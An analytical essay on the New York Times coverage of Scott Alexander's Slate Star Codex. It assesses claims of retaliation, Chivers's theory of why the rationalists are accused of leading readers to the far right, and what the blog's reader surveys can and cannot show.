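On the day of the deletion, Aaronson still told his readers that the article "was going to be positive". Alexander believed that the Times had changed its mind to punish him for protesting. In his reply he wrote that people "in the know", whom he did not name, had warned him that the paper would publish something as negative as possible once it had an excuse. He suspected that Metz had not wanted to write it and had given in to pressure from the paper.

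Alexander had been more careful three weeks earlier, in *Still Alive*. He wrote that the Times first interviewed mostly sympathetic people and, in the week after he deleted the blog, switched to people who hated him. But his contacts in the news industry had told him this was not necessarily sinister, because the paper might have assumed he was hiding something and wanted to know what.

The journalist Elizabeth Spiers, in *My New Band Is*, dismissed the idea of revenge. She argued that most people at the Times had never heard of SSC, that the reporter was probably working on six other stories, and that people unused to press coverage often mistake an unwelcome portrait for malice. In seventeen years in journalism, she had seen only one assignment that was meant to be negative, a tiny item of celebrity gossip. She granted that the article failed to capture the depth of the blog, and that brevity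 sometimes leads to oversimplification. Spiers subscribed to Alexander's new blog, but she acknowledged that she also had reason to resent Silicon Valley, because a technology billionaire had spent $10 million to put Gawker, the site she co-founded, out of business.

Spiers's general point about newsrooms is sensible, but it fits this case badly. After the protests of the previous summer, Metz and his editors can hardly have been indifferent to Alexander. Alexander was still annoyed with Spiers in January 2024, when he repeated that the tone had gone from positive to negative after his protest. An archive of his blog preserves the passage on its page *Elizabeth Spiers*. The timing suggests that the protest affected the article, but it cannot show that anyone intended to punish him.

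Tanner Greer agreed with Spiers that talk of a hit job was "silly and conspiratorial", because Alexander was not important enough to be worth one. But he thought the article had misrepresented Alexander, and came close to calling it malpractice. In *The Framers and the Framed*, he argues that journalists have to simplify when they choose what to investigate, and again when they fit their findings into a small space. They do this with a frame, a ready idea of the kind of story they are telling, and a writer attached to the wrong frame will misperceive his subject even without malice. Greer thought the Times made this worse by choosing its narratives in advance, and had lately committed itself to one about racial and gender inequality. He quoted a former Times editor's recollection that the paper sometimes asked reporters to map out a narrative for their beats a year ahead.

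Greer's theory explains the choice of material well, since Murray, the feminists and women in technology all belong in a story about inequality. His evidence about the newspaper is thinner, because the editor he quoted had joined in 2004 to run its film coverage. A frame fixed in advance also doesn't explain why Metz started with a story about Covid. Most likely, the deletion made Metz wonder what Alexander was so anxious to keep from his patients and employers, and he looked for the answer in subjects that already interested the newspaper. One of ZMD's commenters, admittedly a hostile one, described a transcript from August 2020 in which Metz kept asking how various rationalists had met Peter Thiel, an investor who supported Donald Trump. If that is accurate, the story had changed direction within two months of the deletion. All of this could have happened without an order to retaliate,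 though resentment may have played some part.

On 13 February Aaronson doubted that the article would do lasting harm, and wrote that he would even talk to Metz again. Two days later he announced that his readers had persuaded him not to, because working with Metz, even on a piece about quantum computing, would reward journalism that was "making the world worse". Before he would reconsider, he wanted to know what part the editors had played and how the Covid story had disappeared. In 2024 Metz told ZMD only that he had wanted a conversation from the beginning, and that it "quickly spiraled out of control".

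## Why did Chivers think the rationalists were seen as a route to the far right?

In February 2021, Chivers passed quickly over the Murray sentence because he wanted to explain a broader accusation. Metz, like other writers before him, suggested that SSC and the rationalists lead readers towards the far right, by way of men's rights activism or "race realism", the belief that races differ innately in traits such as intelligence. Chivers found this claim strange, since most of the readers were liberals. He thought it persisted because Alexander could change the minds of people on his own side, and committed partisans regard anyone who does that as a traitor.

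### Writing to persuade

Chivers suspected that his readers could rarely remember an opinion piece that had tried to persuade them. Columnists find it easier, and more fun, to get cheers from people who already agree with them. Opponents may also read the column, often because someone has shared it in anger, but the columnist did not write it for them.

Alexander wrote for people who disagreed with him. Critics of billionaire philanthropy argue that it launders the reputations of the very rich and gives them power that voters can't check, while Alexander thinks it does more good than harm. Chivers imagined a newspaper columnist defending the same view by listing Bill Gates's good deeds and mocking objectors as idiots. Alexander instead showed the critics that he took their worry seriously, telling them "I understand concern about the growing power of the very rich", then explained why he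 feared their campaign would hurt charity more than it hurt billionaires.

He took a similar approach to free speech. The familiar stories are about left-wing activists silencing people on the right, so many on the left treat the subject as an attack on them. In one post Alexander wrote about a woman whose boss, a supporter of George W. Bush, fired her for having a bumper sticker for Kerry and Edwards, the Democratic candidates in 2004.

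Chivers' most important example was the shortage of women in technology, because here Alexander had changed his mind. Alexander argued that sexist attitudes once kept women out of almost every profession, yet women now make up half of new medical and law students, about 75% of new psychologists and 58% of new biologists. Engineering is still only about 20% female. Medicine has a similar divide, with women a large majority of paediatricians and psychiatrists, and men a large majority of surgeons and radiologists. Alexander saw no detectable difference between the sexes in mathematical or engineering ability, and proposed instead that women are, on average, more interested in working with people than with systems or things.

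These figures make it hard to blame the whole gap on discrimination, unless radiologists are far more sexist than psychiatrists. They don't show that interests explain the rest. Medical specialties also differ in hours and training, and upbringing or discrimination can affect people's interests. But Chivers concluded only that discrimination alone doesn't explain the gap, and the comparison supports that.

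Slate Star Codex also moved Chivers leftwards, by convincing him that trigger warnings are a good thing. But it mainly made him less sure about many subjects.

Columnists who annoy their own side like the idea that others just flatter their readers. A contributor to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2023) described the columnist Jonathan Chait's version of this idea as one-dimensional and self-flattering, though not entirely wrong. Alexander's large following suggests that a writer can do well by arguing with his readers. This doesn't refute Chivers' thesis, which requires only that such writing is unusual.

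### Team A and Team B

Chivers divided "the big internet fight" into two sides, with Team A roughly the liberal left and Team B the right. A Team B columnist who attacks Team A does little harm, because hardly anyone on Team A is listening. But Alexander speaks Team A's language and appears to be a member. He called himself a pro-gay Jew who "votes pretty much straight Democrat" in a passage that Chivers had quoted in UnHerd the previous June.

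When Alexander tells Team A that sexism explains less about the technology industry than they think, some of them believe him. They may never join Team B, but they become less certain that their side has all the answers and less willing to fight for it. People who see debate as war and arguments as soldiers will find this more alarming than open opposition. Alexander can say he is a loyal member of Team A who only wants to understand things, but that gives them little reason to trust him, since a spy would say the same.

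Chivers' account plausibly explains why some liberals might dislike Alexander more than they dislike actual conservatives. It explains their accusations much less well, because none of his examples concerns race or the neoreactionaries, which are central to the claim that rationalism is a gateway to the far right. Friends of a liberal who defended billionaires' charities might call him a sell-out, but they would be unlikely to accuse him of recruiting for white nationalists.

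In June, Chivers had discussed some of the more relevant posts, including the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ", Alexander's rebuttal of the neoreactionaries. Alexander also wrote several attacks on Donald Trump, but in one he argued that Trump was not *openly* racist, because Trump kept professing his love for Mexicans and his hope of winning Black voters. Some people concluded from this that Alexander was pro-Trump.

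The FAQ is good evidence that Alexander was not a neoreactionary, but some readers may still have discovered the neoreactionaries through his earlier explanation of their ideas and liked what they found. His 2014 email to Topher Brennan also makes the case less clear, because in it he privately defended the time he spent on the neoreactionaries.

### The reader survey

Chivers' main evidence against the gateway claim was SSC's 2019 survey of its readers. By his account, liberals and social democrats outnumbered conservatives by 8 to 1. Libertarians were more common than conservatives, but neoreactionaries and members of the alt-right only slightly outnumbered Marxists.

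In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019* (2019), 64% of respondents gave Trump the lowest of five ratings, and fewer than 8% gave him either of the top two. The survey had 8,171 respondents, about 7,000 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. Some of the online charts show 5,000 more respondents because of a fault in Google's software, but a commenter who checked the charts against the public data found that the percentages appeared to be correct.

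The sample was large but self-selected. In *Please Take The 2019 SSC Survey*, Alexander invited anyone who had read a Slate Star Codex post before 27 December 2018 to take part, and asked for about half an hour of their time. People willing to spend that long on a blog's survey may not resemble its other readers. Results for small categories should be read with particular caution, since 497 respondents, or 6.3%, said they were enlightened in the literal Buddhist sense.

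People's political labels also don't determine their views on race. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), the average reader was slightly left of centre, at 4.55 on a ten-point scale, and rated Trump 1.7 out of 5. But the average rating for "human biodiversity", the idea Alexander had discussed in his email to Brennan, was 2.7 out of 5, not far below the middle. Some readers who favoured the idea were probably liberal on most other questions, and under Chivers' ratio they would count as evidence that the blog was harmless.

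A single survey also can't show whether reading a blog changed its readers' politics. The liberals in the 2019 survey might have been socialists or conservatives when they started reading SSC. Anyone it had led to the far right might have moved on to other sites and never seen the questionnaire.

In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), 7.4% of 5,975 respondents gave Trump one of the top two ratings, up from 4.3% a year earlier but almost the same as in 2019. This is weak evidence that the blogs were not steadily turning their readers into Trump supporters. If they had been, the figure would probably have risen since 2019, unless the converts left and new liberals replaced them.

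To measure the blog's influence properly, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, ideally starting before they found it, and compare them with similar people who never read it. *Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) used repeated surveys of this kind, with more than 8,000 respondents, to study Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. People who had used Twitter before the purchase moved right afterwards on economic and social issues, especially race, but not on climate, where Musk is less conservative.

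In Slate Star Codex's own survey, respondents reported some information useful for such a study, including how long they had read the blog, whether they had taken earlier surveys, and how their politics had changed in ten years. Simply comparing old and new readers would still be misleading, because those who disliked the blog's politics were more likely to have left.

### Does Alexander change minds?

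Chivers' survey evidence is in tension with his thesis. The 8 to 1 ratio is reassuring if readers stay liberal, but the thesis requires Alexander to change readers' minds. Both can be true if readers keep their political label but change their views on particular questions, as Chivers did. A critic could reply that Chivers has then admitted a mild version of the gateway claim.

Chivers quoted Aaronson, who readily agreed that rationalism is a gateway to dangerous beliefs, in the sense that some people who learn to think for themselves "might think bad things". Aaronson judged the benefit worth the risk. He also thought rationalism could be an "off-ramp" from extremism, because someone who discovers that respectable sources are wrong about one issue can learn from the rationalists to examine each question separately instead of adopting a whole conspiracy theory. Aaronson added that Alexander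 had talked some readers out of voting for Trump precisely because he was charitable to right-wing views.

Alexander's own account is less triumphant. In Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), he quoted Trump supporters' responses to his case against Trump. One found himself nodding along, and another said that some of his views had changed but not his vote. Alexander did not think anyone had suddenly converted. Two readers who had been leaning towards Hillary Clinton felt uncomfortably close to being won over by the pro-Trump arguments in his comments section. Aaronson may have known of other cases, but these readers wavered in both directions.

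Alexander wasn't discouraged, because he thinks persuasion works like psychotherapy. His own opinions had always changed in small steps. If Alexander is right, readers may find it hard to say how a blog has affected their politics, and that applies to Chivers' account of himself too.

### Other explanations

People might also distrust SSC because they object to its views. Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a book about the neoreactionaries, makes this case in a passage quoted by the blog Miniver (2024). She argues that Alexander belongs to a group "seduced by pseudoscientific ideas about the genetics of race", and that white supremacists routinely exploit the group's tolerance. She says his blog created a community that is "extremely fertile grounds for white nationalist recruitment", though she allows that he may be as innocent as he seems.

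Neither the FAQ nor the survey refutes Sandifer's charge, because it doesn't depend on Alexander's intentions or on the politics of most readers. A few recruits among thousands of liberals would be enough to support it. However, her summary doesn't identify any, and the potential for recruitment doesn't show that any took place. She and Chivers partly agree about how Alexander's writing works. Chivers admires his patient, reasonable manner because it wins people over, while Sandifer thinks the same manner makes bad ideas look respectable. Whether she is being partisan depends largely on whether the ideas are bad, which the traitor theory doesn't address.

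Will Wilkinson, a political writer with friends among SSC's supporters, made a related criticism in "Grey Lady Steel Man". He thought the rationalists paid too little attention to how they had selected themselves, and that a mostly white and male group can mistake its own style of argument for objectivity. As a former devotee of Ayn Rand, he had learned how a community that prizes reason can explain its critics' hostility instead of answering their criticisms. Wilkinson was not writing about Chivers, but his criticism applies to Chivers's defence, which gave a psychological explanation of the critics and spent only a few sentences on the possibility that they were right about radicalisation.

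SSC's openness to unpopular opinions could also explain its reputation. Chivers conceded that the rationalists' rules of debate inevitably attracted views "which cannot find expression elsewhere". Whenever Alexander tried to restrict political arguments, readers complained that they had nowhere else to debate the other side. Outsiders who judged the blog by its comments could easily misjudge its readers. Alexander noticed this in 2025, when his commenters seemed to demand the harshest possible punishments for crime, but 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

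The economics writer Noah Smith gave the best statistical defence, in his newsletter Noahpinion. The Bay Area has about 387,000 technology workers. Even if SSC had four times as many regular readers as answered its 2020 survey, and all of them worked in technology there, they would be only 8.3% of that workforce. In fact, only about 40% of respondents worked with computers. Internet companies and their staff gave 92% of their political donations to Democrats in 2020, so if SSC had been spreading right-wing ideas in Silicon Valley, those ideas had little effect.

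Smith's figures are a strong answer to Metz's suggestion that the blog was a window into the industry's psyche, but they do less to answer Sandifer, who was worried about recruits rather than the average programmer. Smith also had criticisms of Alexander. He considered him a conservative and thought Alexander should have banned the Nazis in his comments long before.

These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If Chivers is right, liberals should be harsher on Alexander than on conservatives who hold the same opinions openly. If liberals object to the opinions themselves, they should treat both about equally. If the commenters are to blame, stricter moderation should improve the blog's reputation. If readers are being radicalised, this should be visible in surveys that follow them over time, or in the histories of people who joined the far right.

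Two responses to the Times article offer Chivers some support. A Christian contributor to Mere Orthodoxy called many of the people in the article "my worst enemies", but would not have treated even their ideas the way Metz did. Disliking their views evidently did not make this writer hostile to the blog, and as an outsider, the writer had no reason to feel betrayed by Alexander. The American Conservative's *On Writing Around Censors* suggested that the Times and SSC were much closer than either would admit, and that the newspaper might not want a rival at the top.

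But these are two opinions, both from people outside Team A. Chivers showed only that Alexander had persuaded Chivers himself, and he quoted nobody who attacked Alexander for being persuasive. His theory probably helps explain why Alexander, a courteous liberal, attracts so much anger. A simpler explanation for the content of the accusation is that Alexander discussed race and neoreaction, and let people with extreme views discuss them too.

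### The charge after 2021

Few people seem to have answered Chivers' article directly. Greer's roundup in *The Framers and the Framed* names fourteen writers who had joined the debate, including Smith, Sandifer and Wilkinson, but not Chivers. The others may have overlooked him because he had declined to discuss whether the Times article was a hit job, which was what most of them were arguing about.

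The rationalists have since debated the question among themselves. In *jenn's shortform* on LessWrong, jenn suggested that the community attracts people who are unusually irritated when respectable opinion endorses something obviously wrong. In the 2000s such people were annoyed by Christians who rejected evolution, but newer members are more often annoyed by the social justice movement. On this theory, the community could move to the right without converting anyone. Another user doubted that it had moved, since the share of liberals in LessWrong's surveys looked steady. jenn then withdrew the phrase "becoming right wing", but still saw a small shift, in more frequent links to right-wing writers and greater distrust of government.

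The accusation has grown outside the community. In September 2026 the software engineer Ian Duncan published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, an essay accusing the rationalists of having incubated "race science, and an affection for autocracy". He wrote it after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Metz had worried about what technology executives were reading, but Duncan is more concerned that former members of the community now work in AI laboratories and safety institutes and are asking the public to trust them.
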